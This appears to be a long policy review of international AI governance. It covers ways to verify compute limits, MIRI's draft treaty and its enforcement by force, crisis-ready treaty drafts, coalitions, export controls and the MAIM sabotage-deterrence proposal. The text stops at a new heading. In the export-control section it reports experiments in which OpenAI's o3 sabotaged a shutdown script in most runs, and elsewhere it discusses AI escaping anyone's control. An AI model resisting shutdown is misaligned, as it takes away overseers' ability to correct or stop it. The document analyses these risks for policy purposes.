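Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, and efforts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". Inspectors will probably struggle to tell military AI from civilian AI unless they can examine its inner workings, and states will refuse to allow that because AI will be part of so many other systems. They suggest that governments regulate behaviour instead, since what a state does with a technology is easier to observe than what it has. But nobody can respond to behaviour until the damage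 is done, so this approach would not work for an agreement meant to prevent the creation of an uncontrollable superintelligence.

Coe and Vaynman base their forecast about AI on a historical pattern, and it concerns limits on military uses. A cap on training compute avoids part of the problem because it applies to civilian and military projects alike, so an inspector needs to know how large a training run is but not what it is for. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from between the world wars, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles. Outsiders could have verified that ban easily, but it might have done too much damage to the civilian economy. A cap on AI training would also harm civilians, by delaying or preventing medical and scientific advances. Nor would it solve the rest of the problem, because an inspector inside a data centre might learn what else its chips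 were doing.

### How states could check an AI agreement

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) divides verification into finding chips, checking that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that tests of a model are genuine.

Inspectors could start locating chips at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips there and installing cameras to make sure none leave. New chips could also report their own location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in the answer gives a rough measure of distance. A state that extracted a chip's secret key could fake its answers from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect. Scher estimates, speculatively, that about three factories make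 the main processor for all of the world's AI chips. Smuggling would defeat tracking, which would also miss chips sold before it began. Companies tend to announce their largest data centres, but Scher is unsure whether governments could find the small ones.

Inspectors could use "compute accounting" to learn what the chips are doing. Each data centre keeps a register of its work. Inspectors check the register by repeating a sample of its jobs in a facility that both sides trust. They then calculate whether the unexplained time would be enough for a banned training run. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors could account for 7 million, the other 200,000 would allow roughly 3 × 10^23 operations on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, running at 40% of its top speed. That is less than a third of the 10^24 that Scher and colleagues would allow. If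 inspectors could account for only 6 million, the remainder would be enough to break the limit.

No such trusted facility exists yet, and a state might disguise a banned job as a permitted one. It could also divide a large training run among many data centres so that each had only a little unexplained time.

A cruder method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send little more than text. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. Better ways to train models across slow connections would make this method ineffective.

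Testing a finished model raises different problems, because inspectors must know that they have the model the other state is using, and neither side wants to hand over its model or its test questions. A sealed area within a chip could run code that both sides had approved while keeping each side's data from the other. But existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined state, and the science of testing is immature. No instrument can yet measure whether an AI system will do harm. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with nuclear inspections, where a radiation detector could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical.

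*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines verification methods into six layers, any of which could verify compliance by itself if states fully developed it. The working paper, from the research organisation RAND, draws on earlier studies and 18 interviews with experts.

| Layer | What it checks | Readiness | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record their own activity for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but not secure enough against states | Tampering, or a hidden weakness added by a supplier |
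| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Engineers could add some versions to existing chips, but the strongest need new hardware | Tampering, or traffic disguised as permitted work |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar measurements show whether the declared work adds up | Needs new sensors and trusted facilities | Code or data designed to fool the checks |
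| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Could start soon | A small group of loyal accomplices |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Could start soon | Staff who lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted communications reveal hidden projects | In use for other purposes | Good concealment |

Several weak layers could add up to a strong one. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had an independent 30% chance of exposing a violation, together they would have a 66% chance. That would be enough to deter cheating in the first example above. All six layers at 30% would have an 88% chance. But a ruthless security service could undermine all three layers that rely on people at the same time, by frightening staff and watching their contacts. If each fell to 10%, their combined chance would be only 27%. The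 layers that rely on hardware are valuable partly because intimidation does not affect them.

The hardware layers are also the least ready. Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around them until research makes substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they examined need years of research, but that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. On Coe and Vaynman's theory, physical access has a drawback, because an inspector beside the chips may learn more than a sealed device would report. Research on such devices could therefore improve detection and might also create a workable level of transparency where none exists now.

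### The institute's draft treaty

MIRI has published two versions of a treaty to prevent superintelligence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scher and colleagues revised it that November, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains the revised version article by article.

Besides banning training runs above 10^24 operations, both versions forbid using more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further. Developers would have to report runs above 10^22 operations in advance and let inspectors monitor them. States would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored facilities. The revised version allows exceptions for some specialised projects, such as medical ones.

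These limits are far below the frontier. About 30 models had passed 10^25 operations by 2025, according to MIRI. A low limit leaves more room for error about which models are dangerous, but it makes verification harder. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, while 5,000 would need about six days. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers to detect the use of thousands of chips for several months, but verifying the treaty would mean catching much smaller and quicker violations.

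Better algorithms would also weaken the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, so its developer would not have to report it. The treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher calls verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points, since a small team with ordinary computers could make an important discovery.

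The two versions differ most over who is in charge. The earlier one creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. A majority could order a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. In the revised version, only the United States and China sit on the executive council at first, and they must decide unanimously. A technical body under the council would track chips, monitor training and adjust the limits.

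Because this council also approves short-notice inspections, either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The treaty partly makes up for this by committing both countries to check on each other through their own intelligence agencies.

MIRI suggests that states adopt these measures in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs, and negotiate limits only after that. The incident channel they agreed on in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage. Neither government has committed to the later stages.

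### Enforcement by force

When a state breaks the rules or refuses to join, the treaty's members would normally start with measures such as trade restrictions, frozen assets and an appeal to the Security Council. If those failed, or in an emergency, a member could take "protective actions", including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI facilities. It would need credible evidence, and would have to explain its reasons publicly and stop once the threat ended. Under the earlier draft, members promise not to treat such an attack as aggression and not to retaliate. A state may withdraw on 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large groups of chips. Others may still attack it after it leaves if it tries to build superintelligence.

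This could start a war between nuclear powers. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had already proposed in a 2023 essay in *Time* that governments be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Critics replied that bombing one in Russia or China would be an act of war and could well lead to a nuclear exchange. They also pointed out that India, Pakistan and Israel had stayed outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons without suffering such attacks. Yudkowsky answered that the essay had not called for nuclear strikes, but confirmed that states should be ready to destroy such a data centre even in a country with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as one precedent, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

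MIRI replies that the danger of war exists with or without a treaty, because a government that believed a rival was about to build superintelligence might attack anyway. The treaty would give it other options, such as verification that works without trust, a procedure for settling disputes and an orderly way to withdraw. Coe and Vaynman's theory supports this argument where verification works. States sometimes start a preventive war, meaning a war to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, because they cannot be sure what the rival is doing, and good monitoring removes that reason.

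The treaty could make an attack more likely where verification works badly. The earlier draft requires each state to register the location of its monitored chips within 120 days and to update the register every 90 days. It also asks states to concentrate their chips in a limited number of accessible places. A government that feared attack would see this register as a list of targets. The extra risk may be small for the largest data centres, which foreign governments can probably locate already, but it would be greater for military sites whose purpose is secret.

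Poor verification also makes mistakes more likely. In 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. According to Coe and Vaynman, this conclusion rested almost entirely on presumption, because Iraq had hidden so much in the past. A state that had once concealed an AI project might similarly be unable to prove that it had stopped.

The promise not to retaliate would be weakest in the most dangerous cases. A state that never joined would not have made the promise, and a nuclear-armed member that believed itself innocent would have little reason to keep it. The revised treaty has the council review whether an attack was necessary and proportionate. At first the council would consist of the United States and China, so if one attacked the other, the attacker and its target would have to agree on the verdict.

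## The cases for preparing for a crisis, for smaller coalitions and for deterrence

Under MIRI's treaty, the United States and China would accept severe limits before anything has gone badly wrong. Many writers doubt that they will. Some would prepare rules for governments to adopt after a crisis, and others would start with smaller groups of willing states. Still others would rely on power rather than agreements, by keeping advanced chips from China or threatening to sabotage any AI project that looked dangerous.

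### Preparing for a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London institute Chatham House, that binding coordination on AI is close to impossible today. The United States has no incentive to restrain its AI companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models. Regulators also have far less money than the companies. The £100 million that Britain promised its AI Safety Institute over two years was less than major laboratories spend in a week.

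A disaster caused by AI could change these calculations. Leaders would have to decide quickly, opponents of regulation would find it harder to block them, and doing nothing might look worse than cooperating. But the opportunity would be short, because public attention moves on and companies regroup, and governments that hadn't prepared beforehand would probably miss it.

The argument rests on how governments responded to earlier disasters. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted two conventions, one on early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping the countries affected. The International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, so they had somewhere to negotiate.

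The response to the financial crisis of 2007–08 is the clearest success. Banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at once, and experts understood how the trouble spread. Central banks and finance ministries had emergency powers to act without the usual approvals. Governments turned the existing Financial Stability Forum into a stronger Financial Stability Board, made the G20 their main economic forum and agreed the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. Poorer countries also suffered but had little say in the new rules.

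WannaCry, a program that locked its victims' files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. It cost Britain's health service £92 million, although Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no global body had the authority to act. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the attack with clarifying the norms on which targets states should leave alone, though UN experts had developed those norms by 2015.

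COVID-19 had the scale and urgency to force cooperation, and officially killed more than 7 million people. Yet governments quarrelled over its origin, competed for vaccines and mostly made their own rules, and the World Health Organization could not compel them to cooperate. The pandemic agreement that its members later adopted omits important commitments on sharing vaccines and paying for preparedness, or leaves them non-binding.

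Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from these cases that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if nobody can deny what the problem is, it harms all the major powers equally, people already trust the experts in the field, and bodies for coordinating a response already exist.

Four crises are too few to establish a rule, and only the financial crisis clearly met every condition. Chernobyl fits badly because governments agreed faster than in any of the other cases, even though most of the harm fell on the Soviet Union and its European neighbours and very little on the United States. Governments may have agreed so quickly partly because the 1986 conventions committed them to little. They had to report accidents and gained a way to request help, but they did not have to close any reactors. An AI accident might similarly lead to a duty to report incidents, which the United States and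 China have already begun to discuss, but not to anything as strict as a limit on training.

Governments would prepare by drafting treaties in advance and keeping them until a crisis. One precedent is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of climate-warming refrigerant gases. American officials and their partners had a full draft years before enough governments were willing to adopt it. An AI treaty draft would need separate parts that negotiators could choose from to suit the crisis, and some could come from MIRI's draft. Wilkinson and colleagues also want AI safety institutes to have a formal role in emergencies and developers to build shutdown mechanisms into their systems. They call the approach "explicitly second-best".

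### The orders built after 1918 and 1945

Governments have built international orders after disasters much larger than these. The victors of the First World War founded the League of Nations in 1919 as part of the peace settlement. The US Senate refused to ratify the settlement, so the United States never joined the League, although its president had championed it. Japan and Germany announced in 1933 that they were leaving, and Italy followed in 1937.

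The Allies started planning postwar institutions long before the Second World War ended. They designed the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank at Bretton Woods in July 1944, and fifty states signed the UN Charter in San Francisco on 26 June 1945, while the war with Japan continued. They also kept some existing institutions, such as the International Labour Organization, which was founded alongside the League, moved from Geneva to Montreal in 1940 and became a UN agency in 1946. This history supports the advice to have texts and institutions ready. The Charter gave each of the main victors a veto, which helped to bring in both the United States and the Soviet Union.

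The closest parallel to AI, the attempt to control atomic weapons, is less encouraging. Delegates finished the Charter six weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima, and it made no provision for atomic weapons. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority to control all dangerous atomic activities, with no veto over the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened only in 1957, with a much narrower task. The two leading powers could not agree to put a new technology under common control, even though they had just been through the deadliest war in history and had a new world organisation and a detailed plan.

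### From an AI accident to a nuclear war

The disasters in the Chatham House paper left governments, banks and most hospitals able to respond, but a nuclear war might not. The table applies the paper's four conditions to an AI accident and to a nuclear war.

| Condition | Financial crisis of 2007–08 | Serious AI accident | Nuclear war between great powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can deny what the problem is | Met | Depends on whether investigators can trace the failure | The destruction would be obvious, but any part AI played in it might not be |
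| All major powers suffer equally | Roughly met | Possible, if they rely on similar systems | Unlikely, since some would probably stay out of the fighting |
| People trust the experts | Mostly met | Uncertain, because companies hold most of the evidence | Experts might have no working government to advise |
| Coordinating bodies already exist | Met | A few, mostly advisory | War could destroy some and cut off others |

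New York, where the UN has its headquarters, and London, where Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) is based, are likely targets in a large nuclear war. The International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna and the Financial Stability Board in Basel might escape attack, but their staff would still need electricity, communications and money from member states. It would be easy to preserve copies of a draft treaty but harder to find governments that controlled enough of their territory to carry it out.

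Survivors might also draw a different lesson, because a nuclear war would make them think about nuclear weapons, food and shelter, just as a reactor accident makes people think about reactors. AI would be high on the agenda only if investigators could show that it had helped to cause the war, and much of the evidence might have burned with the data centres.

A near miss is more promising. The Cuban missile crisis left both governments intact but badly frightened, and they set up a hotline the following year. The reasoning from past disasters therefore applies best to a war that almost happened, or to a short one that ended before either side used nuclear weapons.

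Political breakdown is another problem for the plan. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give themselves emergency powers over AI that take effect automatically under certain conditions, with courts and transparency rules to prevent abuse. But a ruler who was dismantling legal limits could weaken those safeguards and keep the powers. And if the emergency were an AI-enabled coup, one of the crises the paper lists, the powers would go to the people who had caused it.

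### Overlapping institutions

Governments can build the parts of a regime that some of them already agree on without waiting for a crisis. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with different members and purposes and no authority above them. One already exists for climate change, and it includes UN treaties, a scientific panel, development banks and a network of cities. For AI, separate bodies could assess the science, set standards, share the benefits with poorer countries and deal with security threats.

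This arrangement would let governments work on several problems at once and choose suitable members for each. They could also begin with non-binding agreements where a treaty would take too long. The Carnegie Endowment sees two main drawbacks. With nobody in charge, institutions may duplicate each other's work and leave gaps. Dissatisfied states can also turn to whichever body suits them, or set up a rival one. Carnegie cites cyberspace as a warning, because discord among the major powers has left the rules there extremely fragmented.

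*Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) makes the best case that such a system could withstand shocks. Turbov and colleagues at Cambridge analysed 1,041 policy documents that nine international bodies, including the UN, NATO and the African Union, produced over a decade. They found that the bodies shared similar priorities, such as accountability for automated decisions, data protection and help for workers, although they had expected splits along geopolitical lines. The bodies' methods differ. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them, while the Asia-Pacific forum APEC relies on human officials to authorise its use. Turbov argues that priorities which come from shared problems are more durable than negotiated frameworks, which can collapse when relations worsen. If friction blocks cooperation in one body, cooperation can continue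 in another.

The documents are good evidence of what these bodies want, but they cover a decade without a war between great powers. The shared priorities would also do little to constrain a government at war. It could protect its citizens' data and retrain its workers while it trained the largest military AI system it could. The institutions might survive because they do not restrain what the warring governments care about most.

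Having several bodies also helps more with some tasks than with others. Suppose that a war broke out and each of four bodies had an independent 50% chance of surviving it. If any of them could publish safety standards alone, there would be a 94% chance that at least one survived to do so. But suppose that a limit on training needed one body to track chips, another to inspect data centres, another to test models and a fourth to impose penalties. The chance that all four survived would be only 6%. In practice their chances would not be independent, since a single government may fund and staff several of them. The United States has recently withdrawn from the World Health Organization and from climate agreements without a war prompting it.

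### The Oslo process

A coalition can write binding rules if it accepts that some important states will stay out. Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and some lie unexploded where a child may later mistake one for a toy. For years, a UN weapons forum that worked by consensus could not agree to ban them. In 2007, frustrated governments began separate negotiations, known as the Oslo process.

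In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues credit four changes in procedure for the success of the talks that produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which has 111 signatories. States had to commit to the goal before taking part, they had a two-year deadline, they could settle disagreements by voting, and campaign groups sat alongside governments. Wan and colleagues recommend the same approach to autonomous weapons and expect the standards to spread even if the largest military powers refuse to join.

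The United States, Russia, China and Ukraine did not sign the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions against each other, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. Wan and colleagues say the convention has damaged the reputation of states that use the weapons, but that did not stop these governments from using or supplying them when they thought the weapons would help. The war also led Lithuania, which borders Russian territory, to leave the convention in March 2025 because it wanted every available means of defence. The convention has stayed in force, but mostly among states that are not at war and do not expect to be.

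A similar treaty on frontier AI would leave out the United States and China, which build most of it. But it would have an advantage that the Oslo process lacked, because American and Chinese AI companies depend on foreign suppliers, while states outside the cluster munitions treaty could make the weapons themselves. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make many of the chips and memory components. If these countries sold only to buyers that followed safety rules, their coalition could affect companies in states that had never joined. The coalition would also come under great pressure from the United States, since Taiwan and South Korea rely on it for their defence. A war over Taiwan might put the most important factories out of action.

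### Keeping technology from rivals

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy in Virginia, reject AI treaties of any size that include China. They believe China favours arms control because it intends to cheat. They argue that courts would enforce the rules in the United States, while the Communist Party would ensure nobody obeyed them in China. They add that China is behind in advanced models and hardware, so it gains from anything that slows the leader. They see the same pattern in Germany's breaches of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments knew about but lacked the will to punish, and in the Soviet Union's record during the Cold War.

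They also think that AI is poorly suited to arms control, which was designed to count weapons and cap their number. The same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and an inspector would find the same inventory in either case. In their view, inspectors could not verify a limit on computing time either. They warn that cooperation may also spread dangerous technology. The American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s shared nuclear materials and training for civilian use, and some of both ended up in weapons programmes.

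Instead of a treaty, Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea the chips, manufacturing tools, software, cloud services and skilled people needed for advanced AI. They also want the United States to develop AI as quickly as possible in the meantime. This strategy doesn't require trusting Beijing or having inspectors in China.

They accept that the advantage would not last, citing estimates that control of these supplies has a "half-life" of five to ten years. Taken literally, a ten-year half-life would leave a quarter of the advantage after 20 years, and a five-year one about 6%. Current controls also have gaps. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and at least 11 Chinese organisations sought access to such chips through cloud services. Tracking chips well enough to stop this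 would also solve part of the problem of verifying a treaty. Without such tracking, denial will fail too, though it would still require less from a rival than inspections do.

Denial also does not make American AI safe. Dodge and Hochberg cite 2025 experiments in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged, in 79 of 100 runs, a script meant to shut it down. They take this as a sign that controlling the spread of advanced AI is very important, but the speed they recommend would leave American developers less time to fix such behaviour.

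Export controls would probably survive the start of a war, because governments tend to tighten them against an enemy. They are much less secure against a change of policy at home, which an election can be enough to bring about. In May 2025, after a change of president, the US Commerce Department withdrew the Biden administration's main rule on the export of AI chips two days before it was due to take effect.

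### Soviet cheating on biological weapons

The history of the Biological Weapons Convention gives strong reason to doubt that a closed and hostile state will keep a treaty. The convention opened for signature in 1972 and bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The United States had given up its offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention, then secretly expanded its own programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

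Western governments suspected the programme existed, but they learned how large it was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence. He agreed to let American and British experts visit, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories to them. Political breakdown exposed the cheating, but it remained unclear whether all of it had stopped.

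This history matches Dodge and Hochberg's account of arms control, in which one side obeys and the other exploits its obedience. But the convention had no inspectors, so a state that broke it ran little risk. The history is therefore strong evidence against an AI treaty that relies on promises, but much weaker evidence against one with reliable verification. Wan and colleagues found that nearly 40% of 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 had no oversight.

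Governments tried to add inspections to the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would fail to catch cheats and might expose secrets about its biological defences and its drug companies. This is the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. AI may be somewhat easier to inspect, since a small laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe but cannot train a frontier model. However, the Soviet programme is a discouraging precedent for relying on whistleblowers to verify compliance. Despite its many employees, no scientist as senior as Pasechnik defected until 14 years after the treaty entered into force.

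### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A government that could not verify a rival's promises might still be able to wreck the rival's AI projects. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed making this threat the basis of a stable system, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

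Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state that alone possessed superintelligence might develop weapons that cancelled out its rivals' nuclear forces. Russia, for example, would not rely on an American promise to use it peacefully. In their view, the most likely route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out all AI research by themselves and each generation designs the next. Because this could leave one country dominant or the AI outside anyone's control, other states would have good reason to stop it. They would also have the means, since frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, most laboratories have poor security and the chip supply is fragile.

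On this view, states will be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anyone approves, so it is safer for them to make threats clearly and escalate gradually. A government would say which activities it would not tolerate and try milder measures, such as a cyberattack, before considering bombing a data centre. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of revenge after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat of disabling a project before it succeeds, so it would work even if the victim never learned who was responsible.

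Researchers at RAND have objected that a state would lose about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well take the risk. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage would still force the state to spend heavily on protection, and that building defences despite warnings would reveal its intentions.

Timing is a harder problem. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, explain that states must be able to detect and stop a dangerous project in less than its breakout time, the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. If spies took three months to discover a project and saboteurs another month to disable it, deterrence could work against a project that needed six months but not one that needed six weeks. Critics fear that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that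 most projections put it at months or years, and that states could set earlier limits if necessary.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to track each other's progress than the proposal assumes. The threat also can't restrain leaders unless they believe it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that, as with nuclear weapons, somebody may not understand the threat. It also argues that deterrence will be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will keep changing what a dangerous project needs.

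### Whether deterrence would survive better than a treaty

The 2026 Gulf war showed how exposed data centres are. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged another in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) says Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power. Asia Times' *What Iran's Amazon data center attacks reveal about modern war* (2026) describes this as the first time a country had deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime. American or Israeli forces reportedly hit a data centre in Tehran the same month, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War*.

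States would still have the means of sabotage after war broke out. But the Gulf strikes came after fighting had started and interrupted banking and other everyday services, so they are not evidence that a threat can persuade a government to slow its AI research. That threat would be much weaker in a war, because a state whose data centres were already under attack would gain little by slowing its research. It would also have good reason to hide or fortify what was left, making it harder for its enemies to see what it was building.

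Deterrence might hold up better under democratic erosion. It doesn't depend on regulators, courts or legislation, and an autocrat's data centres are as vulnerable as an elected president's. A coup or civil war would be more dangerous, because the new leaders might not know which activities rival states had vowed to stop, or might not control the data centres, in which case warning them would have no effect.

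Simple threats are therefore more robust than a treaty, but they are the least stable form of MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja say that its more stable forms include verification and enforcement, and they hope that deterrence will eventually lead to enforceable agreements. Those agreements would be as vulnerable in war as any others. After a war, however, governments could renew their threats at once, without ratifying anything.

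Deterrence could also make war more likely. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high when states rely on threats of sabotage and low under a coordinated halt, though MIRI, their employer, campaigns for such a halt. In the earlier survival formula, suppose a war were half as likely to end deterrence as to end a treaty, so that a fell from 0.8 to 0.4. If the threats also doubled the yearly chance of war from 0.5% to 1%, deterrence would last only as long as the treaty, and there would be twice as many great-power wars. Deterrence compares better with an unrestrained race, which would also raise the risk of escalation, according to *Against racing to AGI*.

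Some critics of MAIM would rather prepare to withstand AI's dangers. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and greater resilience in place of threats. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes that the United States protect its AI industry against disruption and develop defences against AI-enabled attacks, without trying to win the race or slow it down. A government could do this without a rival's consent, and the defences would still be useful if a treaty failed. But they would not prevent another country from building an AI system that nobody could control.

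## Whether AI makes great-power and nuclear war more likely

The survival formula was tested on the assumption that AI triples the yearly chance of a great-power war, but that figure was only an illustration. Judging AI's real effect on war requires starting with why states fight.

War destroys lives and property that both sides value, so both would nearly always prefer some peaceful settlement to fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one, and identified three obstacles. The first is a commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides but neither can trust the other to keep it once power shifts. The second is private information. Each government knows more about its own strength and determination than its rival does and has reason to exaggerate them, so the two may disagree about who would win. The third is indivisible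 stakes, such as a throne, which are hard to share, though Fearon thought they seldom caused wars because governments can usually offer something else as compensation. Governments also make mistakes, and leaders may start wars that mainly harm other people.

### Secret capabilities and winner-takes-all races

Satellites can count ships and missile silos but reveal little about what a rival's AI can do. The AI Frontiers commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that governments can estimate the size of a rival's data centres but not how its models would perform in battle. Governments have misjudged simpler weapons. In the 1950s many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers, and then in missiles.

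A secret advantage is also hard to use in bargaining. Suppose a government's AI found a way to shut down a rival's air defences. Proving that it works would show the rival what to repair, so the government would probably keep it secret. The rival would go on trusting its defences, and each side might expect to win a war.

Two contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, draw opposite conclusions from this uncertainty. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the period before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a broad range of tasks. Governments may misjudge each other's progress during that period, so faster and more open development could be safer. Miles Brundage considers the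 speed itself dangerous, because companies and states under pressure neglect safety and have less time to prevent a crisis. Kreps expected full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, and AI has since advanced faster than that suggests. But her argument also depends on rivals disclosing enough about their training and tests for others to follow their progress, and competition has done more to speed up development than to make it open.

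Some leaders may see AI leadership as indivisible because they fear that a state that falls behind will never catch up. China deters the United States with only 16% as many nuclear warheads (about 600 against 3,700), but AI Frontiers argues that few leaders would tolerate having only 16% of a rival's AI capability. Two governments with this fear could still share the profits from advanced AI, or control of it, but neither could accept second place.

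### A state that expects to fall behind

The commitment problem is the most serious of Fearon's obstacles to bargaining in the case of AI. Governments keep many bargains because they expect retaliation if they break them. A state far enough ahead in AI might no longer fear retaliation, so its rivals would have little reason to trust its promises.

Suppose states A and B are dividing something worth 100 points, and A would have a 70% chance of winning a war over it today. Each side would lose 10 points by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting now is worth 60 points to A on average (70% of 100, less 10) and 20 to B. A peaceful split of 70 to 30, in line with each side's chance of winning, would leave both better off.

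Now suppose that B's progress in AI will soon reduce A's chance of winning to 30%. B could then demand 70 points and leave A with 30. B can promise today not to do this, but nobody could enforce the promise. A expects 60 points from fighting now and 30 from waiting, so it attacks. A state is tempted to start a preventive war whenever it expects to lose more by waiting than by fighting.

War between nuclear powers does far more damage. If it carried a 10% chance of a nuclear exchange in which A would lose 500 points, A's expected loss from war would rise by 50 points to 60, and fighting now would be worth only 10 points. A would prefer to wait, which is worth 30 points. But if A believed that B's AI would leave it defenceless, waiting would be worth nothing, and A would attack despite the nuclear danger.

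| A's chance of winning later | Expected cost of war to A | Value of fighting now | Value of waiting | A's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 60 | 30 | Attack |
| 65% | 10 | 60 | 65 | Wait |
| 30% | 60 | 10 | 30 | Wait |
| 0% | 60 | 10 | 0 | Attack |

But an attack would make sense only if A were more than about 86% certain that B's AI would leave A defenceless, because waiting would be worth 70 points if the AI changed nothing. Intelligence agencies could rarely be that certain about a rival's future technology.

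Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios and judged preventive war unlikely in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A plausible explanation is that a state with AGI would know what it stood to lose and might expect its lead to limit its losses in a war, while a state without AGI would be attacking a stronger enemy on uncertain evidence.

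Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, adds that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a false belief that a rival is about to win could be as dangerous as a true one. But a government that is behind may not want to stop its rival. China might prefer to let American companies do the expensive research, steal or copy the results and then put them to use faster. An attack on American laboratories would cut off that supply. A government that did want to interfere could choose sabotage or hacking over open war, though either might escalate.

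### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

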